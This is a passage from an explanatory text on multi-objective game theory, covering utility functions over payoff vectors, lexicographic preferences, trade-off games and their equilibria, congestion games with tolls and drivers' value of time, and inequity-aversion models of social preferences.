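A utility function is monotonic if utility rises whenever one objective rises and none falls. Weighted sums with positive weights have this property. Minimums and thresholds have only a weaker version, in which raising an objective may leave utility unchanged but never lowers it.

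Sometimes a higher payoff on an objective lowers utility. *Decision Methods and Models* (Cordone, 2024) gives the example of daily calorie intake, where an expert might judge 2,200 to 2,600 best and anything below 1,000 or above 6,000 worst. An analyst who wants a monotonic function in this case has to redefine the objective, for instance as closeness to the healthy range.

Monotonicity can also fail by accident. The commuting game records costs as negative numbers, so multiplying two of them gives a positive number. The shared taxi, (−10, −10), would get a product of 100, and the taxi alone, (−20, −10), would get 200, even though the shared taxi dominates it. The sum of squares would also rank the taxi alone higher.

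A commuter could instead score each option by multiplying the money left over by the minutes left over. With a budget of 25 and 40 minutes available, the shared taxi scores 15 × 30 = 450, the train 200 and the taxi alone 150. With a budget of 100 and 31 minutes, the train drops to last place because it leaves only one minute. The budget and time limit are part of the commuter's preferences, since changing them can change the ranking.

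### Units, zero points and ranges

Giving two objectives equal weights sounds neutral. The ranking it produces depends entirely on the units:

| Units, with both weights equal to 1 | *a* | *b* | *c* | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars and hours | 10 | 9 | 10 | *a* and *c* tie, then *b* |
| Dollars and minutes | 69 | 245 | 482 | *c*, *b*, *a* |
| Cents and hours | 901 | 504 | 208 | *a*, *b*, *c* |

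The savings are identical in all three rows, but counting in minutes produces the opposite order from counting in cents. To keep the same preferences when hours become minutes, a player must divide the weight on time by 60. The statement "time and money matter equally to me" therefore has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies an amount of each.

The product doesn't have this problem, because switching to minutes multiplies every product by 60 and doesn't change their order. But it does depend on the zero point. If the player counts 10 dollars they already have, the vectors become (19, 1), (15, 4) and (12, 8), the products become 19, 60 and 96, and *c* overtakes *b*. Those 10 dollars wouldn't affect the choice of a player who uses a weighted sum, because they add the same amount to every option. The minimum depends on both the unit and the zero point. In dollars and minutes the three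 minimums are 9, 5 and 2, so a player who uses the smaller number as the utility would now pick *a*.

A common remedy for the problem of units is to rescale each objective so that its lowest available amount counts as 0 and its highest as 1:

(amount − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

Cordone recommends combining rescaled values of this kind using weights that add up to 1. The units then no longer affect the result, but the weights depend on which options are available.

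Suppose a player puts 0.6 on rescaled dollars and 0.4 on rescaled hours. The utilities are 0.6 for *a*, 0.43 for *b* and 0.4 for *c*. A fourth option, (−5, 1), costs 5 dollars and saves one hour, and all three others dominate it. Adding it stretches the range of dollars from 7 to 14, so each dollar counts for half as much, and the utilities of *a*, *b* and *c* become 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The player now prefers *c* to *a* because of an option that nobody would take. To prevent this, the analyst has to raise the weight on dollars in line with their range. Weights of 0.75 and 0.25 restore the original order.

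### Valuing each objective separately

A weighted sum is the simplest case of an additive utility function,

u(x, y) = v₁(x) + v₂(y),

where v₁ and v₂ can be curved. The sum of squares has this form. So, less obviously, does the product. For positive amounts, ranking vectors by x × y is the same as ranking them by log x + log y, as Bouyssou and Pirlot point out.

The two versions rank sure outcomes identically but can rank lotteries differently. A coin toss between *a* and *c* has an expected product of 12.5, while a sure (3, 4) has a product of 12. A player whose cardinal utility is the product therefore prefers the coin toss, but a player whose cardinal utility is the sum of logarithms is indifferent between the two.

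An additive utility function requires preferential independence, which means that if two vectors have the same amount of some objective, that amount doesn't affect which vector the player prefers. An additive function requires this because the shared amount adds the same number to both vectors' utilities.

In the standard counterexample, a diner who prefers red wine with beef and white wine with fish has no single ranking of wines that holds for every main course. Taking the minimum of the objectives as the utility also fails, because going from 2 to 3 dollars is worth something to a player with 5 hours but nothing to a player with 1. Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame such failures on badly chosen objectives. On this view, the diner should list how well the food and wine go together as a separate objective.

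Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) gives the classic result on when independence is enough for an additive utility function, and Wakker's *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations* (1988) states and generalises it. The result covers preferences that are complete, transitive and continuous, which here means that tiny changes in a vector never make a preference jump. If at least three objectives matter to the player, such preferences have an additive utility function exactly when they are independent. If only two matter, the preferences must also satisfy the Thomsen condition.

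The number of objectives matters because independence applies to groups of objectives as well as single ones. With dollars, hours and comfort, independence requires that a player's trade-offs between dollars and hours not depend on comfort. With only dollars and hours, there is no third objective to hold fixed, so independence requires only that more dollars are better at every number of hours and more hours are better at every number of dollars, which is true of anyone who always wants more of both.

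A player who adds up the two amounts and counts the smaller one twice, so that u = x + y + min(x, y), illustrates the gap. This player always wants more of both, and picks *b*, with utilities of 11, 13 and 12. The player is also indifferent between

- (0, 3) and (1, 1), which are both worth 3;
- (1, 7) and (3, 3), which are both worth 9.

If the preferences had an additive form, these indifferences would mean that v₁(0) + v₂(3) = v₁(1) + v₂(1) and v₁(1) + v₂(7) = v₁(3) + v₂(3). Adding the equations and cancelling the common terms gives v₁(0) + v₂(7) = v₁(3) + v₂(1), so the player would have to be indifferent between (0, 7) and (3, 1), but these are worth 7 and 5. The Thomsen condition requires that a player who is indifferent between (a, y) and (b, x), and between (b, z) and (c, y), is also indifferent between (a, z) and (c, x).

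Keeney and Raiffa work with an equivalent test based on trade-offs. Let r(x, y) be the rate at which a player at (x, y) would give up hours for a little more money, which economists call the marginal rate of substitution. In Cordone's statement of the test, the rates at opposite corners of any rectangle must have the same product. For the rectangle with *a* and *c* at two of its corners, this means

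r(9, 1) × r(2, 8) = r(9, 8) × r(2, 1).

For a player who multiplies, r is y/x, and both sides equal 4/9. For the player who counts the smaller amount twice, the left side is 1/2 × 2 = 1 and the right side is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

### Putting one objective first

A lexicographic player compares vectors on one objective and uses the other only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before their second. If the player ranks dollars first, no number of hours can make up for losing one cent.

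When there are only finitely many vectors, a lexicographic player still has a utility function. If all amounts are whole numbers from 0 to 9, 10x + y works and gives *a*, *b* and *c* the values 91, 54 and 28. Debreu showed in 1954 that this becomes impossible when both amounts can be any real number. Suppose there were such a function u. For every x, the player prefers (x, 1) to (x, 0), so some fraction lies between u(x, 0) and u(x, 1). If x′ is larger than x, the player prefers (x′, 0) to (x, 1), so the fraction for x′ is larger than the fraction for x. Every real number x would therefore have a different fraction. But there are more real numbers than fractions, so u cannot exist.

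The preferences in this argument are complete and transitive. They just make too many distinctions for the real numbers to keep up with.

The problem can arise even in a game with finitely many outcomes, because mixed strategies let probabilities vary continuously. A player whose cardinal utility is 10x + y avoids it, because this player maximises expected utility and is lexicographic only about sure outcomes. A player who is lexicographic about gambles too compares expected dollars first, and expected hours only if those are equal. This violates the continuity condition of von Neumann and Morgenstern. The player ranks (0, 1) between (0, 0) and (1, 0) but prefers any chance of (1, 0), however small, to a sure (0, 1), so no lottery between (0, 0) and (1, 0) is exactly as good as (0, 1).

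For years game theorists believed that this did no harm. The mathematician Robert Thrall had written that such utilities were "perfectly satisfactory for game theory", and standard works repeated the claim. Fishburn, in *On the Foundations of Game Theory* (1972), showed that it was false even for zero-sum games with two actions each. One of Fishburn's examples adds a tie-breaker to matching pennies. The table gives Player 1's vectors, and Player 2's preferences are the exact reverse:

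| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: top** | (1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| **Player 1: bottom** | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

The first objective is the payoff from matching pennies, and the second is a small bonus for playing top. If Player 2 chooses left at least half the time, Player 1's only best response is top; at exactly half, the bonus breaks the tie. If Player 2 chooses left less than half the time, Player 1's only best response is bottom. But Player 2's best response to top is right, and to bottom is left, so the game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies.

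The game does have an equilibrium if Player 1 instead values the first objective 1,000 times as much as the second and Player 2 again wants the reverse. Player 1 tosses a fair coin, and Player 2 chooses left with probability 0.4995, which is just far enough below half to cancel the bonus. If Player 1 is lexicographic, no adjustment is small enough, because any departure from half outweighs the bonus.

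Fishburn also found games in which a player has no safest strategy. Suppose top-left gives Player 1 (1, 0), bottom-right gives (0, 1), and the other two cells give (0, 0). If Player 1 plays top with a small positive probability q, Player 2 has to avoid left, and Player 1 is sure of at least (0, 1 − q). A smaller q improves this guarantee, but at q = 0 Player 2 can safely choose left, and Player 1 gets nothing. Since there is no smallest positive probability, no choice of q is best.

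Some lexicographic games do have equilibria. *Distribution-Valued Games* (2021) narrows the search for them in zero-sum games by showing that any equilibrium must also be an equilibrium for the most important objective taken alone. In the matching pennies example, the only candidate is therefore for both players to flip fair coins, and the bonus rules it out. *Endogenous games with goals* (2013) presents another lexicographic game without an equilibrium and concludes from Nash's theorem that no ordinary game can represent those players' preferences over mixed strategies.

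One response is to use a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (2021) proposes a "lexicographic Nash equilibrium", in which a player may be able to gain on a less important objective by deviating, but only by risking a loss on a more important one. For two players, one can compute it by solving the game for the most important objective, keeping all the solutions, and choosing among them by the next objective. In Fishburn's example, the players would meet this condition if each chose by tossing a fair coin. If Player 1 switched to top for the bonus, Player 2 could reply with right and win the pennies every time. This deterrent depends on Player 2 noticing and reacting, whereas in a Nash equilibrium no player can gain by deviating even if nobody reacts.

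### Finding out a player's rule

A single choice may reveal a lot or very little about how a player values payoffs. A player who picks *b* can't be using a weighted sum, but one who picks *a* might be using a weighted sum, squares, a product with powers, an easy threshold or a lexicographic order.

Analysts therefore usually ask about trade-offs directly. Bouyssou and Pirlot describe a consultant choosing an office. One candidate is 20 minutes from home and has 70% of the consultant's clients nearby, and the two other remaining candidates are 25 minutes away. The analyst asks how many more clients would make up for 5 extra minutes of travel. The consultant says 8 percentage points, so the analyst replaces the office with an equally good imaginary one that is 25 minutes away and has 78% of clients nearby. All three offices now have the same travel time, so the analyst can ignore it. Similar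 swaps remove the level of services and the floor area from the comparison, until one office dominates the others. The chosen office is the most expensive of the five original candidates.

The same questions can reveal the shape of a utility function. Suppose the consultant, starting from 78%, wants 10 more points to accept another office's 5 extra minutes. Then the step from 70% to 78% is worth as much as the step from 78% to 88%, and each further client is worth a little less. A weighted sum of minutes and percentages would miss this. Repeating the question gives a whole scale, but an error in an early answer carries over into later ones, and people have to judge offices that don't exist.

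Another approach is to collect rankings of options and treat each as an inequality. "I prefer *c* to *a*" becomes v₁(2) + v₂(8) > v₁(9) + v₂(1), and a linear program can check whether any additive function satisfies all the inequalities. Usually either many functions do or none does. If none does, the player may want to reconsider an answer. Hayes and colleagues describe software that fits a statistical model of the utility function to a user's pairwise comparisons, assuming that more of each objective is better.

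Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to derive weights by asking which objective is more important, because a weight depends on units and ranges that the question leaves out. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* (1995) found in two experiments that participants ignored how far each objective could vary when they stated importance weights directly. They did better when they compared specific trade-offs or "swings" from an objective's worst level to its best, but they still adjusted their weights too little. A drawback of trade-off questions was that they led people to put more weight on their most important objective than the other methods did.

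Cordone suggests checking for careless answers by asking about every pair of objectives and seeing whether the results multiply correctly. If the first objective has twice the weight of the second, and the second has three times the weight of the third, the first should have six times the weight of the third. A bias that affects all the answers in the same direction could pass this check, and even a small bias can matter in a game. In the commuting game, a commuter whose utility is a weighted sum prefers a taxi alone to the train if a minute is worth more than 0.75. If a minute is worth 0.70 to X, but the questions lead X to answer 0.80, the analyst will get X's best response wrong when Y takes the train.

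## How players' trade-offs decide which game is played

Fred Rigby once worked in an operations research group that analysed a battle in which one side was trying to move its forces and the other to stop them. Each pair of strategies led to a delay for the moving side and to some losses, so the group needed to know how many hours of delay mattered as much as a given loss. Every attempt to estimate this exchange rate failed, and the group instead assumed several arbitrary rates and solved an ordinary game for each (Shapley and Rigby, 1959, *Equilibrium points in games with vector payoffs*).

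Each of those ordinary games is a trade-off game, which we get by replacing every payoff vector in a multi-objective game with the utility its receiver assigns to it. In the group's analysis, the vectors stayed the same, but each exchange rate gave a different game, and these games need not have the same equilibria.

### Building the trade-off game

Take a multi-objective game (N, A, p) and a utility function uᵢ for each player, and keep the players and actions as they are. For each action profile a, look up the vector pᵢ(a) that player i receives, and replace it with the number

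fᵢ(a) = uᵢ(pᵢ(a)).

The result, (N, A, f), is an ordinary finite game. If the players use mixed strategies, player i's expected payoff in it is

Σ uᵢ(pᵢ(a)) × s₁(a₁) × … × sₙ(aₙ).

A player who maximises this sum works out the utility of each outcome and then averages these utilities. We call this criterion average utility; it is known in the literature on multi-objective games as "expected scalarised returns", or ESR. It suits a commuter who must not be late on any day. A commuter who has to stay within a monthly budget cares about the average payoff vector instead, and the construction may not work for them.

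Rădulescu and colleagues use the trade-off game to prove that every finite multi-objective game has a Nash equilibrium if all players maximise average utility. The trade-off game is finite, so it has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. This is also an equilibrium of the original game, because each player maximises the same average utility in both games.

The proof works for utility functions of any form, including ones that jump at a threshold or rank lopsided vectors above balanced ones. The players apply these functions only to the fixed vectors in the table, never to a mixture of vectors, so each player's expected utility is still linear in that player's own probabilities.

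The players need numerical utilities, which is why Fishburn's lexicographic version of matching pennies could lack an equilibrium. *Multi-attribute bi-matrix games* (Lahiri, 2026) gives a similar example in which one lexicographic player is enough to cause the problem. The column player gets the same amount of the less important objective in every cell, so only the row player can use it to break ties.

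### The commuting game for every pair of weights

Suppose a commuter's utility is a weighted sum, with weight w on cost and 1 − w on time. The three possible trips then have these utilities:

| Trip | Payoff vector | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Shared taxi | (−10, −10) | −10 |
| Taxi alone | (−20, −10) | −10 − 10w |
| Train | (−5, −30) | −30 + 25w |

When the other commuter takes a taxi, this one should too if −10 > −30 + 25w, which means w is below 0.8. When the other takes the train, this one should take a taxi alone if −10 − 10w > −30 + 25w, which means w is below 4/7, or about 0.57. So a commuter with a weight below 4/7 always takes a taxi, one with a weight above 0.8 always takes the train, and one with a weight between these limits takes a taxi only if the other does. In terms of money, the limits correspond to valuing a minute at 0.75 and 0.25, respectively.

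Ignoring weights that fall exactly on a limit, the equilibria are:

| | Y's weight below 4/7 | Y's weight between | Y's weight above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **X's weight below 4/7** | Both take a taxi | Both take a taxi | X takes a taxi, Y the train |
| **X's weight between** | Both take a taxi | Both take a taxi, or both take the train, or both randomise | Both take the train |
| **X's weight above 0.8** | X takes the train, Y a taxi | Both take the train | Both take the train |

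In eight of the nine cases, at least one commuter has a choice that is best whatever the other does. The other commuter can predict it and respond, so there is only one equilibrium.

Only three rankings of the vectors respect dominance, and each matches one of the three ranges of weights. Since pure equilibria depend only on rankings, the pure equilibria in the table hold for every commuter who dislikes both cost and travel time, even if their utility isn't a weighted sum. But they require the analyst to know which range each commuter is in, and the commuters to know this about each other.

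When X always takes a taxi and Y always takes the train, they travel separately and neither wants to switch. X would like Y to share the taxi, but Y would rather save 5 by taking the train. The game fixes an equal split of the fare, but both could do better with an uneven one. If X paid 16 and Y paid 4, X would save 4 compared with riding alone, and Y would pay 1 less than for the train and arrive 20 minutes sooner. Each player's new payoff vector dominates the old one, so both would accept this split whatever their weights.

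The difficult case is the one in which both weights are between the limits. If both are 0.7, the shared taxi is worth −10 to each commuter, the train −12.5 and a taxi alone −17. Both would prefer to share a taxi, but if they are both on the train, neither will switch without the other. In the mixed equilibrium, X is indifferent between taxi and train because Y takes a taxi with probability

q = (7w − 4) / (2w),

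where w is X's weight. With both weights at 0.7, each takes a taxi with probability 9/14, or about 64%, and gets an expected utility of −12.5, no better than if both took the train.

In the mixed equilibrium, each commuter's probability of taking a taxi depends on the other's weight. If Y becomes thriftier and Y's weight rises to 0.75, X must take a taxi 83% of the time to keep Y indifferent, while Y's own probability stays at 64%. An observer would see a change in X's behaviour, although only Y's preferences have changed. The equilibrium is fragile, because if either commuter takes taxis slightly more often than it requires, the other's best reply is to take one every time.

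Commuters who are stuck taking the train could switch to sharing a taxi if one of them acted on different weights. Suppose X starts travelling as if w were 0.5, and so always takes a taxi. X rides alone at first, but once Y notices the pattern, Y's best reply is to join. X's utility, measured with X's true weights, then rises from −12.5 to −10.

Asadollahi, Hawkins and Hale (2026), in *Online Scalarization in Vector-Valued Games*, design a learning algorithm that uses this possibility in repeated games. One part of the algorithm chooses actions using the current weights. A slower part tries different weights, each for a block of rounds, and evaluates the results by the player's true weights. In an experiment on a game with two equilibria, play converged to the one the player truly preferred about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for a standard learning method. This works only if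 the other players adapt to what they observe. An opponent who chose every reply to hurt the player could cancel the benefit.

### Equal vectors without a common interest

For the (Im)balancing act game, replacing each vector with the two players' utilities gives the following trade-off game, with Player 1's utility first:

| | Player 2: L | Player 2: M | Player 2: R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: L** | 16, 0 | 10, 3 | 8, 4 |
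| **Player 1: M** | 10, 3 | 8, 4 | 10, 3 |
| **Player 1: R** | 8, 4 | 10, 3 | 16, 0 |

This game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. Whatever row Player 1 chooses, Player 2's best reply leads to the vector (2, 2), which gives Player 2 a utility of 4 and Player 1 a utility of 8. But Player 1 can then always get 10 or 16 by switching to another row.

In one equilibrium, Player 2 always plays M and Player 1 plays L and R with equal probability. Against M, Player 1 gets a utility of 10 from either L or R and only 8 from M. Player 2 gets a utility of 3 from M, while L and R would each give 0 or 4 with equal probability, an average of 2. Play always ends at (3, 1) or (1, 3), and neither is either player's favorite outcome.

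Player 1 can also mix unevenly. If Player 1 plays L with probability p and R otherwise, playing L is worth 4 − 4p to Player 2 and playing R is worth 4p. Neither exceeds 3 when p is between 1/4 and 3/4, so M is still a best response for Player 2. All these equilibria give Player 1 a utility of 10 and Player 2 a utility of 3. Player 2 can guarantee at least 3 by playing M, and Player 1 can guarantee an average of at least 10 by mixing L and R evenly. Since Player 1's utility is always 16 minus twice Player 2's, neither can expect more against a careful opponent.

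If the players had the same utility function as well as the same payoff vectors, the game would always have a pure equilibrium. Their utilities in each cell would be equal, so neither player could gain by leaving the cell with the highest utility. If both players used the product, for example, all three cells with (2, 2) would be equilibria. Their interests would not conflict, but they might still fail to coordinate. Player 1 might choose L hoping that Player 2 chooses R, while Player 2 chooses M hoping that Player 1 does too.

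Rădulescu and colleagues explain in their survey that research on systems of several learning agents usually classifies a problem as cooperative if all the agents receive the same reward. This makes sense when the reward is a single number that every agent wants to maximise, but agents that receive the same reward vector can still be opponents.

### Opposed vectors with a common interest

The reverse can also happen. Rigby brought the problem of delays and losses to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. In *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, Shapley (1956) studied games in which one player wants to maximize every component of a payoff vector and the other wants to minimize every component. If both players use the same weights, the trade-off game is zero-sum, because whatever one gains, the other loses. Shapley pointed out that it is generally not zero-sum if they use different weights.

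In a battle like Rigby's, suppose one outcome delays the moving side by 6 hours and costs it 1 vehicle, while another delays it by 2 hours and costs it 4 vehicles. The defender values an hour of delay and a lost vehicle equally, so the outcomes are worth 7 and 6 to the defender. The moving side considers losing a vehicle twice as bad as losing an hour, so they are worth −8 and −10 to the moving side. Both sides prefer the first outcome, even though every hour of delay and every lost vehicle helps the defender and hurts the moving side.

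In the extreme case, the defender cares only about delay and the moving side cares only about losses. The two numbers in each cell can then take any values, so a game with opposed payoff vectors can become any two-player game, including the prisoner's dilemma.

All equilibria of a zero-sum game give a player the same utility, so it doesn't matter which one the players have in mind. When a game stops being zero-sum, the players also lose this guarantee, and the choice of equilibrium can matter a great deal. For example, two commuters may be in an equilibrium where both take the train, when both would prefer the equilibrium where they share a taxi.

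### When players disagree about crowding

A congestion game is one in which players choose among shared resources, such as roads, and a resource becomes less attractive as more players use it. In the simplest version, each player chooses one resource, and everyone who uses resource k gets the same payoff Sₖ(n), where n is the number of users. In 1973, Robert Rosenthal found that these games have a potential, a single number that goes up by exactly as much as a player gains whenever that player switches. To calculate it, add up

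Sₖ(1) + Sₖ(2) + … + Sₖ(nₖ)

for every resource k, where nₖ is its current number of users. A player who leaves a resource removes the last term of its sum, which is what the player was getting there. Joining another resource adds a term equal to what the player gets there.

Like a shared utility function, the potential rises whenever a single player gains by switching. The arrangement with the highest potential is therefore a pure equilibrium, since no player can gain by switching alone. Players who keep making improvements one at a time must also eventually reach an equilibrium, because the potential can't rise forever in a finite game.

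Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, studies games in which each player has their own payoff function for each resource. This is a natural assumption if each road has a vector of travel time, scenery and safety, and drivers value these differently. The game still has a pure equilibrium if each player chooses one resource and no player's payoff from a resource increases as it gets more crowded.

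The proof adds the players one at a time. Each new player takes the resource that suits them best, which may make one of its existing users want to leave. That user moves to another resource and may displace someone else. Milchtaich shows that nobody moves more than once in this chain of moves, so it ends with everyone content, and the next player can join.

Milchtaich applies the result to foraging animals. In an experiment he cites, six sticklebacks were fed at both ends of a tank, at a different rate at each end, and divided themselves roughly in proportion to the food. According to the theorem, an equilibrium would exist even if the fish preferred different foods or differed in how much risk from predators they would accept for a meal.

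However, the potential and the guarantee that improvements will lead to an equilibrium are both lost. Milchtaich's example has three players and three resources, A, B and C. Each player has a favourite resource, an acceptable one and one that they avoid completely. With the numbers multiplied by 6 for convenience, the favourite is worth 4 alone and −2 when shared with one other player, and the acceptable one is worth 2 alone and −1 when shared. Player 1's favourite is C and B is acceptable; Player 2's favourite is A and C is acceptable; Player 3's favourite is B and A is acceptable. Suppose they start at B, A and A, and take turns to make their best available move:

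| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | A | Player 1 moves to C and goes from 2 to 4 |
| C | A | A | Player 2 moves to C and goes from −2 to −1 |
| C | C | A | Player 3 moves to B and goes from 2 to 4 |
| C | C | B | Player 1 moves to B and goes from −2 to −1 |
| B | C | B | Player 2 moves to A and goes from 2 to 4 |
| B | A | B | Player 3 moves to A and goes from −2 to −1 |

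After six moves, each an improvement for the player who made it, the players are back where they started. No potential function can exist, because it would have to rise with every move and still return to its original value. The players could repeat this cycle for ever, even though each player could have their favourite resource to themselves.

The cycle depends on the order of moves. If Player 3 moved before Player 2 in the second row, all three would have their favourites and would stop. Milchtaich proves that from any starting point, some sequence of best replies leads to an equilibrium, so players who move one at a time in random order will reach one with probability 1. With only two resources, they will reach an equilibrium whatever order they move in.

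*Weighted Congestion Games With Separable Preferences* (Milchtaich, 2009) reports that the potential still exists if players agree on how much crowding costs at each resource and differ only in a fixed cost or benefit of using it. Two drivers can disagree about how much they like the coast road, as long as an extra car on it bothers them equally. The potential then only needs an extra term for each player's fixed cost. *Congestion games with player-specific constants* (Mavronicolas, Milchtaich and colleagues, 2007) shows that if each player's constant multiplies the crowding cost instead, a weaker kind of potential exists, which is still enough to rule out cycles.

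These results weaken when a route consists of several roads. *The Equilibrium Existence Problem in Finite Network Congestion Games* notes that there may be no pure equilibrium if each driver has their own cost function for every road. *Complexity of pure nash equilibria in player-specific network congestion games* proves that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete, even for two players, so no known method is fast on every network.

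### Tolls and the value of time

On Interstate 405 near Seattle, drivers can pay to use an express lane or stay in the free lanes. A $3 toll that saves 10 minutes is worth paying to anyone who values their time at more than $18 an hour. But the time saved depends on how many others pay, so the drivers are playing a congestion game.

Suppose four drivers each choose one of two lanes, and a lane with n drivers takes each of them 10n minutes. Dana values a minute at $1, and the other three value it at $0.20. Without a toll, two drivers use each lane and everyone takes 20 minutes. Dana values that time at $20, and the others value it at $4 each.

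If one lane has a $9 toll, Dana uses it alone and takes 10 minutes, for a total cost of $19. The other three drivers take 30 minutes in the free lane, which costs them $6 each. None of them wants to join Dana, since 20 minutes plus the toll would cost $13. If the road authority gives each of these three drivers $3 from the toll, whichever lane they use, their net cost falls to $3, and all four drivers are $1 better off than before the toll.

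The whole gain comes from the difference in how the drivers value time. The toll increases their total travel time from 80 to 100 minutes, so it would make them worse off as a group if they all valued time equally.

A fixed toll preserves the potential, even though the drivers have different values of time. Dividing a driver's costs by their value of time changes only the scale of their utility. The $9 toll becomes 9 minutes for Dana and 45 for each of the others, and the travel time is the same for everyone. The drivers then differ only in a fixed cost, as in Milchtaich's 2009 result.

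The road authority still has to consider who uses each lane as well as how many do. Suppose it wanted one of the other drivers in the toll lane and Dana in the free lane. The toll would have to be at most $6 to keep the other driver in the toll lane and at least $10 to keep Dana out. No toll can do both, although the authority could easily get Dana into the toll lane in the other driver's place. *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (2026) finds the same problem in a model where traffic changes over time. When all drivers value time equally, a planner can support a traffic pattern with tolls that balance the costs of different routes. When two groups value time differently, no tolls can balance the costs for both, and whether any tolls can support a pattern may depend on which drivers take which route.

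The usual advice to a planner is to charge each driver for the delay they cause to others. In the example, an extra car delays everyone in its lane by 10 minutes, which costs Dana $10 but the other drivers only $2 each, so a planner who only counts cars can't tell how much to charge. In *From Aggregate Observations to Social Optimum*, Fujishima (2025) proposes a way round this for a planner who knows how many drivers of each type there are. The planner works out the best arrangement, then sets tolls as if each road already carried the mix of drivers it would carry in that arrangement. The tolls are wrong at first but become right as drivers adapt. For two types of driver, a simple network and one standard model of adaptation, Fujishima proves that this leads to the best arrangement from any starting point in which every type uses every route.

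Fujishima cannot use a potential function because tolls in this scheme change with traffic, so dividing them by a driver's value of time no longer leaves a fixed cost. Surprisingly, a planner who could see every driver's type and charged the exact cost of delay at each moment might do worse, because the drivers could settle into a suboptimal arrangement.

Estimates of how much people differ in the value they place on time vary. Cook and Li (2024), in *Value Pricing or Lexus Lanes?*, estimate that the average morning driver on Interstate 405 would pay $20.40 to save an hour, with 90% of drivers between $17.16 and $22.59. Buchholz, Doval and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, study riders in Prague who choose between cheaper taxis and ones that arrive sooner. They find an average of $13.21 an hour, but the top quarter of riders value time about 3.5 times as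 much as the bottom quarter. The first study measures the value of time on the road, and the second measures the value of time spent waiting. Buchholz and colleagues also observe the same riders repeatedly and find that most of the variation is unrelated to the time or place of the trip.

Cook and Li estimate that drivers in the poorest quarter gain the most from the Seattle tolls, mainly because they tend to travel farther on the highway, and the toll buys more time per dollar on longer trips. Rich and poor drivers therefore face different payoff vectors, which explains more of the difference in how the tolls affect them than their different values of time do. Drivers as a group lose $29,100 a day before the $37,600 in toll revenue is spent, so whether they benefit overall depends on how that money is used.

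A difference in the value of time matters more in some games than in others. If the fares in the commuting game were in dollars, the three kinds of commuter would be separated at values of time of $15 and $45 an hour. The middle 90% of the Seattle drivers fall between these values, so any two of these drivers would face the same problem of coordinating on a shared taxi. In Prague, the bottom quarter of riders would mostly fall below $15 and the top quarter mostly above it, so the game would depend on which two riders met.

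## Money for oneself and money for others: evidence that people differ

Someone sharing $20 with a stranger might have to choose between splitting it equally and keeping $17. If the two objectives are money for oneself and money for the other person, the options have payoff vectors (10, 10) and (17, 3). The choice depends on how the person trades one objective against the other. Economists call such trade-offs social preferences.

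Nearly every commuter wants a cheaper and faster trip, but when the second objective is somebody else's money, people may disagree on whether more is better.

### Disliking being behind and disliking being ahead

The best-known utility function for these vectors comes from Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999). If x is the player's own money and y is the other person's, then

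u(x, y) = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0).

α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much they dislike being ahead. Only one of the two deductions can apply at a time. A selfish player has α = β = 0 and values (17, 3) at 17 and (10, 10) at 10. A player with α = 1 and β = 0.6 values (17, 3) at 17 − 0.6 × 14 = 8.6, so they prefer the equal split.

Handing over a dollar narrows a player's lead by two dollars, so it is worthwhile if β is above 0.5. With a β of 1, a player would be willing to burn a dollar just to reduce their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt consider implausible. They therefore assume that β is at least 0 and below 1. They also assume that α is at least as large as β, but set no upper limit on it. A player with an α of 4 who is behind would pay $1 to make the other person lose $1.25.

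The formula is a weighted sum whose weights change at the point where both people have the same amount:

- when the player is ahead, u = (1 − β)x + βy;
- when the player is behind, u = (1 + α)x − αy.

The second weight is negative for anyone who dislikes being behind, so the function isn't monotonic. A player with α = 1 values (5, 5) at 5 and (6, 12) at 0, although (6, 12) gives both people more money.

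### A prisoner's dilemma that can have two equilibria

Suppose two players each get $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $5 and the other gets nothing. The table shows one player's payoff vectors, with their own money first, and the utilities from the formula:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | (3, 3), worth 3 | (0, 5), worth −5α |
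| **Player defects** | (5, 0), worth 5 − 5β | (1, 1), worth 1 |

This player should defect against a defector, because −5α is never above 0. The player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if 3 > 5 − 5β, that is, if β > 0.4.

If both players have a β above 0.4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. If either player's β is below 0.4, that player defects whatever the other does. The other player's best reply is then to defect too, however much they dislike being ahead, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

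Disliking being behind makes cooperating riskier, though it doesn't affect whether mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. A player with β = 0.6 and α = 1 should cooperate only if the probability that the other player will cooperate is above 6/7, or about 86%. If α is 4, the threshold is about 95%.

The order of moves also matters. Suppose a selfish player moves first and knows that the second player has a β above 0.4. The second player will match the first player's move, so the selfish player gets $3 by cooperating and $1 by defecting. Fehr and Schmidt cite two experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than people who chose at the same time.

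### Given and effective matrices

Social psychologists had a similar idea well before 1999. *Interdependence theory*, a survey chapter, traces it to John Thibaut and Harold Kelley's work in 1959 and their fuller statement in 1978. They distinguish the given matrix, which shows how good each outcome is for each person considered alone, from the effective matrix, which guides what people do. People turn the given matrix into the effective one by considering such things as the other person's outcomes, their future together or a social norm, a step Kelley and Thibaut call a transformation of motivation. The effective matrix plays the same role as the trade-off game.

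If we treat the dollar amounts in the prisoner's dilemma as the given matrix, several simple transformations lead to different games:

| What the player wants | (3, 3) | (5, 0) | (0, 5) | (1, 1) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most money for themselves | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Defect |
| Highest total | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Cooperate |
| Largest lead | 0 | 5 | −5 | 0 | Defect |
| Smallest gap | 0 | −5 | −5 | 0 | Do what the other does |

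A player with positive α and β combines the first and last of these aims.

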